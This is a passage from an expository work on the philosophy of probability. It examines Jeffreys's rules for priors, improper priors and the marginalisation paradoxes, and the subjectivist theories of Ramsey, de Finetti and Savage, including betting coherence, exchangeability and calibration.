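Jeffreys's prior for an unknown chance lies between the uniform prior and Haldane's rule. It gives the range from 0.50 to 0.51 a probability of about 0.006, and the range from 0.01 to 0.02 about 0.027. The second range gets more because chances of 0.01 and 0.02 are much easier to tell apart than chances of 0.50 and 0.51 from the same number of tosses.

For a single unknown, the rule reproduces his earlier ones. It gives an even spread for the mean of a normal law when σ is known, and 1/σ for σ when the mean is known. But if both are unknown it gives 1/σ², and every further unknown mean adds another factor of 1/σ. Jeffreys called this unacceptable. Suppose, for example, that a chemist weighs each of a hundred substances twice with the same balance. The differences within the pairs are good evidence about the balance's errors, but under the general rule her estimate of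 σ² will be about half the true value, and weighing more pairs will not correct it. Jeffreys therefore kept an even spread for the means and applied the rule only to the other unknowns, because the true weights and the precision of the balance have nothing to do with each other. That is a sensible judgement about the problem, but it does not follow from the rule.

He reported other difficulties with the rule. If r is the expected number of events in a fixed time, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/√r, although he had found 1/r quite satisfactory. For a correlation coefficient, the rule gave him two different priors, depending on whether he varied the two standard deviations or held them fixed, and he got a third from a model that interprets the correlation as a chance. He could not say that any of the three was better than a uniform prior.

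### Different plans, different priors

These choices often make little difference. The table gives the probability that the next ball is white after 20 of the first 30 were white, and the probability that the fourth seed gives a yellow flower after the first three did.

| Prior | After 20 of 30 | After 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 21/32 = 0.656 | 4/5 |
| Jeffreys's rule | 20.5/31 = 0.661 | 7/8 |
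| Haldane's rule | 20/30 = 0.667 | 1 |

Jeffreys remarked that an ordinary change of prior matters about as much as one extra observation. After thirty draws, this effect is negligible beside the sampling uncertainty of about 0.09. It does matter after three draws, when Haldane's prior makes the gardener certain how the fourth seed will turn out.

A problem of principle remains even where the numbers are close. I(θ) is an average over all the results that an experiment might give, so it depends on the experiment. Suppose we mean to stop drawing at the tenth black ball instead of the thirtieth ball. If θ is the proportion of white balls, the expected number of draws is 10/(1 − θ), and each draw contributes 1/[θ(1 − θ)] to the information, so I(θ) is 10/[θ(1 − θ)²]. The prior becomes proportional to

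1 / [√θ × (1 − θ)].

If we draw until the tenth black ball and again get 20 white and 10 black, Jeffreys's rule gives a probability of 20.5/30.5, or 0.672, that the next ball is white, instead of the 0.661 it gives when we fix the number of draws at 30. If we had planned to stop at the twentieth white ball, the probability would be 20/30.5, or 0.656. The balls drawn are the same and the likelihoods are proportional, as in the two plans for tossing a coin. Jeffreys objected to P values because they depend on results that did not occur, and the same objection applies to his own rule. A uniform prior gives 21/32, or 0.656, under all three plans.

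Jeffreys's rule gives the same probabilities whether we describe the runner by his time or his speed, but the prior meant to express our ignorance of him can depend on the instrument we intend to use. If we time him with a stopwatch whose errors have a fixed spread in seconds, the rule gives an even prior over times, and the probability that he takes less than 15 seconds is 0.50. If we instead use a radar gun whose errors have a fixed spread in yards per second, the rule gives an even prior over speeds, and the probability is 0.67.

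In a partial reply, Jeffreys suggested that 1/r may express complete ignorance of a rate, while 1/√r may express "just enough information to suggest that the experiment is worth making". Experimenters choose a design because they already know something, and he took this as a warning for all designed experiments. Somebody who plans to wait for ten black balls presumably doesn't think that black balls are one in a million. But the reply works only when the plan reflects such knowledge. If two people know equally little about a bag, and one stops at the tenth black ball because a colleague told her to, the instruction is no evidence about the bag. Jeffreys's principle that the same data lead to the same probability then requires equal priors, which his rule does not give them.

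### Priors that add up to infinity

The 1/σ prior also breaks the usual rule that probabilities add up to 1, because its total is infinite both below and above any positive value of σ. Statisticians call such priors improper. Jeffreys pointed out that using 1 for certainty is only a convention, and he used infinity instead when the possible values have no bounds. A critic had objected that the probability of σ lying between any two given values would then be 0, so σ could not be finite. Jeffreys replied that if we know nothing about σ, it would be a remarkable coincidence to find it in an arbitrarily chosen range, and that a probability of 0 does not make something impossible.

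In estimation the infinite total usually does no damage, because a few observations are enough to make the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Jeffreys also noted that scientists do have bounds on σ in practice, because an instrument must read to less than the standard error and cover a wider range than the observations are likely to. If σ lies between 0.001 and 1,000, the 1/σ prior has a finite total, and the results after a few observations are practically the same as without the bounds.

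The bounds do matter before any observations. With these bounds the probability that σ is less than 1 is 1/2, but with an upper bound of 10 it is 3/4. With no bounds the ratio of the two parts is infinity divided by infinity, and Jeffreys wrote that we then attach no value to the probability that σ is greater or less than a given number. He regarded this as a proper statement of ignorance, but it is hard to reconcile with his first axiom, which requires "σ is less than 1" to be more probable than "σ is greater than 1", less probable or equally probable. His account of complete ignorance had become similar to Keynes's incomparable probabilities.

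In 1973 the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek showed that improper priors can lead to contradictions, which they called marginalisation paradoxes. Suppose two lamps each fail at a constant rate. The first lamp's rate is unknown, and the second's is either the same or three times as high, with both hypotheses equally probable beforehand. The lamps last exactly the same time.

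Bob knows only that the two lifetimes were equal. The probability distribution of their ratio does not depend on the unknown rate, so he needs no prior for that rate, and he finds a probability of 4/7 that the lamps have the same rate. Alice also knows how long the lamps lasted, and spreads her prior for the unknown rate evenly from 0 to infinity. She finds a probability of 8/11, and would have found the same for any lifetime. So if Bob adopts Alice's prior, he knows that learning the lifetime will raise his probability from 4/7 to 8/11, which means it should already be 8/11.

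A prior that adds up to 1 cannot produce this result, because Alice and Bob would then be reasoning from one consistent set of probabilities. If Alice spread her prior evenly from 0 to some enormous limit, she would be practically certain that the rate was enormous, and lamps that lasted even an hour would surprise her greatly. Jeffreys himself objected to spreading a prior for σ evenly for this reason. With his prior, proportional to 1/rate, Alice also gets 4/7 and the paradox disappears.

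But Jeffreys's priors can also lead to inconsistent conclusions. Scientists often want to know μ/σ, the size of an effect relative to the scatter of the measurements. With Jeffreys's usual prior for a normal law, which is uniform in μ and proportional to 1/σ, the conclusion about μ/σ depends on the data only through Student's t, calculated for a mean of zero. The distribution of t depends only on μ/σ, yet a person who knows only t cannot reach the same conclusion from any prior for μ/σ. The prior that removes this conflict is 1/σ², which Jeffreys had rejected, and which gives a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3 that the third measurement lies between the first two. So no single prior for μ and σ both removes the conflict and gives 1/3. Jeffreys's significance tests are not affected, because in them he made the spread of the prior for μ proportional to σ.

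Lindley had used improper priors in his textbook, but in the published discussion of the 1973 paper he concluded that they had to be abandoned, and withdrew what he had written. Many Bayesians still use them for estimation, and check in each problem that the posterior probabilities add up to 1. This check would not have caught Alice's mistake, because her posterior probabilities did add up to 1.

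### What the prior is supposed to state

Jeffreys's most general defence was that a prior for ignorance is "merely the formal statement of that ignorance" and makes no claim about the world. He compared it with part of an ordinary question. Someone who asks "Is Mr Smith at home?" conveys that he does not know, that he wants to know, and that he thinks the other person knows. The prior corresponds to the first of these, and the posterior probability gives the answer. In his first preface he wrote that people sometimes find it paradoxical that an answer depends on the question as well as on the observations, when "it should be a platitude".

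This is a good defence of the priors in his significance tests. A geneticist who asks whether a ratio is exactly 3:1 is asking a different question from one who asks what the ratio is, and she can reasonably put some prior probability on exactly 3:1. The defence works less well for estimation. Asking how long the runner takes is the same as asking how fast he runs, but a uniform prior over times and a uniform prior over speeds give different answers.

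Jeffreys also argued that results from different priors differ much less than the results of statisticians who agree about little except that they must reject the prior. This is often true of estimates from moderate samples, but not of tests, in which the Bayes factor K changes in direct proportion to the width of the prior under the alternative hypothesis.

Later statisticians have judged the rules more by how they perform than by whether they express ignorance. Robert and colleagues regard the construction of priors from measures of the difference between laws as one of the fundamental aspects of Jeffreys's book, though they find the book's mathematical rigour typical of its time. Lindley admired the book but could not accept a rule that makes the prior depend on the sampling plan. The 1/σ prior now has a justification that Jeffreys did not give, because Bayes factors that use it can still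 serve as e-values.

Jeffreys came to see priors more as conventions than as the only possible expressions of ignorance. This fits the aim he stated at the start of his book, "not to prove induction; it is to tidy it up". Scientists who adopt his conventions and share their data will reach the same conclusions, which is useful in the way that common units of measurement are. But this falls short of his claim that a proposition has exactly one probability on given data. Jeffreys has not shown that a chemist who departs from the convention by using a different prior has made a logical error.

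## The subjectivist account of frequencies

If a chemist can depart from Jeffreys's conventions without making a logical error, two careful people may assign different probabilities given the same data. Subjectivists accept this. They agree with Jeffreys that a probability is a degree of belief, not a frequency, and that a law of nature can have a probability just as a coin toss can. But they deny that the evidence fixes a single reasonable value.

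The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this view in 1926, and de Finetti reached it independently at about the same time. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*, Émile Borel had anticipated their definition in a 1924 review of Keynes's book. De Finetti gave a full account in his 1935 Paris lectures, published in English as *Foresight* (de Finetti 1992). The American statistician L. J. Savage built on de Finetti's work in a 1954 book, later revised as *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972).

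Ramsey, the mildest critic of frequencies, allowed that a proportion in a class is one legitimate meaning of "probability" and denied only that it measures partial belief. Savage went further. He objected that on a frequency theory it is meaningless to say that France is very unlikely to become a monarchy within ten years. He also accused frequentists of circular reasoning. When asked how they know that real tosses are close enough to an ideal random sequence, they answer that geometers also learn from experience when a pencil mark will do as a point. Savage replied that geometers may appeal to experience but a theorist of probability may not, because he has to explain how people learn from it. This reply works against anyone who wants frequencies to support all inference, but von Mises did not want that.

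Ramsey rejected Keynes's logical relation between propositions because he could not perceive any such relation, and he could have objected to Jeffreys on the same ground. Savage called theories of this kind "necessary" views, and described Jeffreys's book as "an ingenious and vigorous defense" of one. He regarded a necessary view as a subjectivist theory with enough added rules to leave no room for individual judgement. He suspected that nobody would ever find enough rules that everyone had to accept, but admitted he had no strong argument for this. Jeffreys's trouble with his rules for priors supports the suspicion.

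The two sides still had much in common. Savage said that much of his London lecture, which opens *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues 1962), came directly from Jeffreys. De Finetti wrote in a 1974 preface, quoted in the blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part V)*, that Jeffreys's ideas were independent of his own and "more or less similar".

### Betting rates

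Subjectivists define a person's probability for an event by the bets she thinks fair. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. If she is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 60p, her probability of rain is 0.6. Her price reflects only her own opinion, unlike the prices in Shafer and Vovk's game.

Her prices must obey the rules of probability, or someone can make her lose money whatever happens. If she values a ticket on rain at 60p and a ticket on no rain at 50p, she will pay £1.10 for the pair. Exactly one of them will pay out £1, so she loses 10p. If her prices are 60p and 30p, she will sell the pair for 90p and again lose 10p.

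A similar argument leads to the product rule. Suppose her probability of rain is 0.5, her probability of a gale if it rains is 0.4, and her probability of both is 0.3, when the rule requires 0.2. A bookmaker makes three bets with her:

1. She buys, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if there is both rain and a gale.
2. She sells, for 40p, a ticket that pays £1 if there is a gale, and agrees to refund the 40p if it stays dry.
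3. She sells, for 20p, a ticket that pays 40p if it rains.

She is 30p up before the weather is known. If it stays dry, she refunds 40p. If it rains without a gale, she pays 40p on the third ticket. If it rains and there is a gale, she receives £1 on the first ticket and pays £1 on the second and 40p on the third. She loses 10p in every case. De Finetti called a person coherent if no set of bets at her own prices would guarantee her a loss.

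One objection is that nobody has to bet. A subjectivist can answer that the bets only reveal a conflict in the person's valuations. The tickets on rain and on no rain are together worth exactly £1, and she has priced them at £1.10. Another objection is that a person may value her second thousand pounds less than her first, so her prices depend on the size of the bet. Savage therefore started from preferences instead. On his definition, someone thinks one event more probable than another if she would rather have a prize depend on the first.

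He was less satisfied with his answer to a third objection. His theory implies that he could determine his own probability that the next American president will be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, and he plainly could not. Assigning probabilities to one's probabilities does not help, because a person who is equally inclined to put the figure at 0.4 and at 0.6 can average the two and again have a definite betting rate of 0.5.

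Coherence is a weak requirement. Someone can coherently be 99 per cent sure that an ordinary coin will land heads next time, however many times it has landed tails. De Finetti needed a further idea to connect beliefs with frequencies.

### Exchangeable trials

A sequence of trials is exchangeable for a person if the order of the results makes no difference to her probabilities. With three tosses of a coin, for example, she gives the same probability to heads, heads, tails as to heads, tails, heads and to tails, heads, heads. De Finetti proved that if she judges an infinite sequence exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution M over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for any n trials, her probability that a given k of them succeed and the other n − k fail is

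∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dM(θ).

The probability of k successes in any order is this multiplied by the number of possible orders. For each value of θ, the expression inside the integral is the probability of the results if the trials are independent and each has probability θ of success. So her probabilities are an average, or mixture, of those for independent trials. She bets as if somebody had picked a coin from a bag of differently biased coins and M were her opinion about which one it was.

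We can see why by imagining a million exchangeable tosses. If she learned that 600,000 of them would be heads, every order of those heads and tails would be equally probable for her. The first few tosses would be like draws without replacement from a bag of 600,000 white balls and 400,000 black ones. With so many balls, replacement makes almost no difference, so each of these tosses would have a probability of almost exactly 0.6 of landing heads, whatever the others showed. Since she does not know the number of heads, her probabilities are an average over all the possible numbers, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. As the number of tosses grows without limit, the approximation becomes exact, and M is her opinion about the long-run proportion of heads.

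Suppose M is uniform, so that she regards every long-run proportion as equally likely. Her probability of two heads followed by a tail is

∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

Her probability of the same three results followed by another head is

∫₀¹ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20.

After she has seen two heads and then a tail, her probability of a head on the fourth toss is therefore (1/20)/(1/12) = 3/5. Laplace's rule of succession gives the same value.

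De Finetti's theorem needs an infinite sequence. Suppose a bag holds one white ball and one black ball, and someone draws both, one after the other. White then black and black then white each have a probability of 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But they can't be a mixture of independent trials, because any mixture that gives white a probability of 1/2 on the first draw also gives two whites a probability above zero. Jeffreys could therefore object that de Finetti, like von Mises, relies on trials that nobody can carry out, but the objection has little force here, because in 1980 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version for finite sequences. If the trials observed are a small part of a long exchangeable series, their probabilities are close to those of some mixture of independent trials.

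### Unknown chances and limits

The theorem explains why a person's beliefs follow observed frequencies. The table gives the probability of heads on the next toss for three people who all regard the tosses as exchangeable. Anna's M is uniform. Ben expects a bias towards heads, and his M is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ). Clare is certain that the coin is fair, so her M assigns probability 1 to θ = 1/2.

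| Results so far | Anna | Ben | Clare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| 2 heads in 3 tosses | 0.600 | 0.769 | 0.500 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.500 |
| 600 heads in 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.500 |

Anna and Ben began with very different opinions, but after a thousand tosses their opinions nearly matched the observed frequency and each other. They only kept their opinions coherent and, unlike Reichenbach, used no rule for projecting frequencies.

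Exchangeability also excludes the gambler's belief that a tail is due after several heads. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, a head can never lower the probability of a head on the next toss, because the average of θ² is at least the square of the average of θ. Anna gives probability 1/2 to a head on the first toss, and 2/3 to a head on the second if the first is a head, so the tosses are not independent for her. Statisticians who speak of independent tosses with an unknown probability mean that the tosses would be independent for someone who knew θ.

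Subjectivists can therefore talk about an unknown chance without defining it as a limit or treating it as a property of the coin. Savage considers a statistician who says that he does not know a coin's probability of heads but is sure it is at most one half. In subjectivist terms, he regards the tosses as exchangeable, and his M gives no weight to values above 1/2. His probability of n heads in a row is then at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, which describes only his opinions about possible results. Savage thought this made Carnap's two concepts of probability unnecessary. He also criticised writers who relied on subjective judgement only when neglecting very small probabilities, saying that they "embrace subjective ideas, but only gingerly".

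The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn with no hidden chance to discover. It starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability of drawing white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and after those draws the next ball is white with probability 3/5. All the probabilities are the same as Anna's. The proportion of white balls settles down as the draws continue, but nothing in the urn at the start determines the value it settles at.

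Anyone who judges an infinite sequence exchangeable should expect the frequency to have a limit. For each value of θ, the law of large numbers gives probability 1 that the proportion of successes tends to θ, so the mixture gives probability 1 that it tends to some limit. The probability that the limit lies in a given range is the weight M gives that range. Jeffreys and Wrinch's swinging series is then possible but has probability 0, and one need not postulate that limits exist.

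This step uses countable additivity, which de Finetti and Savage declined to require for coherence. Without it they can still make strong statements about finite series. For every value of θ, the probability is more than 99.5 per cent that the proportion of heads after 20,000 tosses will be within 0.01 of the proportion after 10,000. The same therefore holds for anyone who regards the tosses as exchangeable, whatever her M. For a practical person, this may be a better statement than one about a limit.

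### Judging that the order does not matter

Frequencies guide a person in this way only if she has already judged the trials exchangeable, and observations do not force her to make that judgment. Suppose Anna judges a hundred tosses exchangeable, and they give fifty heads followed by fifty tails. She has to ignore the order, so her probability of another tail is exactly 1/2. Yet almost anyone, probably including Anna, would expect another tail.

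In that case she did not regard the tosses as strictly exchangeable. Savage made a similar point about the normal law in his London lecture. If one of fifteen measurements lies far from the rest, or if the readings rise steadily in the order they were taken, everybody starts to doubt the model, and so presumably had some doubt about it all along. Someone with such doubts can use a weaker judgement, which de Finetti called partial exchangeability. She might, for instance, treat tosses that follow a head separately from those that follow a tail. In the hundred tosses, a tail was followed by another tail 49 times and never by a head. With a uniform distribution for tosses that follow a tail, she gives another tail a probability of 50/51.

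But this too is a judgement, and she cannot learn from the data which of the many possible patterns to allow for. A frequentist who assumes independent trials with a constant probability is no better off, since that assumption is stronger than exchangeability. Fisher also needed such a judgement to treat his data as a random sample. So the objection does not favour the frequency theory, though it shows that de Finetti's theorem does not derive inductive reasoning from coherence alone.

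### Clare's certainty and the convergence of opinion

Clare is coherent, but she never learns anything about the coin. Even after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, her probability of heads on the next toss stays at 1/2, although the probability of getting 600 or more heads with a fair coin is less than one in a billion. Savage showed that a person ignores the evidence from an exchangeable sequence in this way only if her M puts all its weight on one value. More generally, if her M gives no weight to some range of values, no evidence will ever give that range any.

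Subjectivists reply that hardly anyone is as certain as Clare. Suppose she had allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the coin was biased, with its chance of heads equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, her probability that the coin is fair would have fallen below 1 in 20,000. Lindley advised people to always leave room for such doubts, and called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

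The advice is good, but a strict subjectivist cannot call Clare unreasonable for rejecting it, since she breaks no rule of coherence. Jeffreys can, because she denies before any toss that the coin is biased, which breaks his fifth rule. On this point Jeffreys's theory seems closer to what people mean by "reasonable".

Savage explained the objectivity of science by the agreement that evidence produces. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 0.6 chance of heads. Then 600 heads in 1,000 tosses multiply the odds on the biased coin by more than 500 million, the same factor by which Ville's gambler multiplied his money. Someone who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the bias now has odds of over 500,000 to 1 in its favour, so they and a colleague who began at even odds are both nearly certain that the coin is biased. Savage proved the general result for a finite number of hypotheses that predict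 different frequencies. Under the true hypothesis, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio against any rival is a sum of independent terms with a positive average, so the ratio grows without limit. Everyone who gave the true hypothesis some probability can therefore expect to become nearly certain of it.

This agreement has limits. A person who began with odds of 10¹⁸ to 1 against the bias would still put them at more than a billion to one after those thousand tosses. Savage acknowledged that any programme of observations fixed in advance will probably leave some pairs of opinions far apart, even though neither opinion rules anything out. He used this against Fisher's argument from large samples that priors are unnecessary, answering in Savage and colleagues that no amount of evidence narrows the opinions left open to a small range. People can learn from the data how to change their opinions,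 but not which opinion to start from.

Opinions also converge only if people agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the data. Two people who both regard the tosses as exchangeable agree on this. If one of them instead thinks an accomplice is switching coins in a complicated pattern, they may draw different conclusions from the same thousand tosses.

### Stable frequencies

De Finetti's theorem is about opinions, so it gives no reason why the proportion of heads in real tosses should settle down. If the proportion never settled down, Anna would have broken no rule and would only have observed something to which she had given a probability of 0.

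De Finetti was content with this, and summed up his view in the slogan "Probability does not exist", but many scientists are not. Laboratories all over the world find that half of any large quantity of radium decays in about 1,600 years. A subjectivist can explain why the physicists agree, since they have all observed much the same frequencies, but not why the frequencies were the same. The natural explanation is that radium atoms have a certain chance of decaying, whether or not anyone has an opinion about them.

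Frequency theories do not explain this either, because saying that the probability of decay is a stable frequency only restates the fact to be explained. An explanation has to come from a physical law, and a subjectivist can believe in such a law as firmly as anyone else. But if the law contains chances, she has to decide whether to treat them as facts, as Lewis did, or as a convenient way of describing her own expectations. If they only describe her expectations, it is hard to see how the law could explain anything that happened before there were people.

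### Matching beliefs to frequencies

Some writers think that a reasonable person's beliefs must agree with frequencies more directly. Ramsey imagined a man who, whenever he sees a yellow toadstool, believes to a certain degree that it is unwholesome. Ramsey thought the best degree of belief for the man to have is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. So he used frequencies to judge degrees of belief, though he did not define them as frequencies.

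Statisticians call a forecaster well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent probability of rain, and similarly for every other figure. Calibration is a useful check, but it does not measure how well she separates wetter days from drier ones. Suppose it rains on 26 days out of 100. A forecaster who announces 26 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated. Another announces 90 per cent on twenty days, of which eighteen are wet, and 10 per cent on the other eighty, of which eight are wet. She is also perfectly calibrated, but only her forecasts help people decide when to carry an umbrella. De Finetti favoured scoring forecasts by the square of their errors, which rewards both qualities. The first forecaster's average score is 0.19 and the second's is 0.09, where lower is better.

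Calibration faces the earlier difficulties again when it is used as a rule for forming beliefs. If beliefs had to match observed frequencies, then after two heads in three tosses the probability of a head on the next toss would have to be 2/3, whatever one knew about coins. The rule is reasonable after a long series, but by then Anna and Ben satisfy it without needing the rule. Someone also has to choose the class of forecasts in which to count successes, just as the insurance company had to choose a class for Margaret.

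Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns the result each day must be certain that she will be well calibrated in the long run. Real forecasters are often poorly calibrated, so coherence requires people to have a confidence in themselves that experience may not justify. A subjectivist can treat a bad record as evidence and correct her forecasts, but only if she allowed in advance that her judgement might be poor.

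### Jaynes and Good

Two writers took positions between Jeffreys and the subjectivists. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes read *Theory of Probability* as a student in 1946, and thought most of it such obvious common sense that he could not understand why Jeffreys was so defensive. Like Jeffreys, he held that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He sharply distinguished such probabilities from frequencies, which he regarded as facts about the world that one can estimate.

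Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the greatest entropy, which is the sum of −p log p over the possible results. This is the most evenly spread of those distributions. If we know only that a die's average score is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule assigns a probability of 0.054 to a one and 0.347 to a six, with the other faces in between. The rule gives a definite answer, but people seldom know an average exactly without knowing anything else. If the average comes from a thousand throws, they also have the counts for each face, and should use them.

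Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, was closer to the subjectivists. He started from a person's own comparisons, such as judging rain tomorrow more credible than the collapse of the roof above her. She can then use the theory of probability to derive further comparisons and discover contradictions. He called a set of beliefs reasonable if no contradiction emerges, so on his definition two people can have different reasonable beliefs. He doubted that anyone could construct a generally applicable theory that did not start from personal judgements. He also advised scientists who publish evidence for a hypothesis to state how probable they thought it beforehand, because leaving this out gives "only a superficial appearance of objectivity".

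Unlike Jeffreys and Savage, Good did not assume that a person can compare every pair of beliefs. A person may therefore have only a range of probabilities, rather than one specified to unlimited decimal places. If she cannot choose between Anna's distribution and Ben's, for example, her probability of heads ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 before the first toss and from 0.600 to 0.602 after 600 heads in a thousand tosses.
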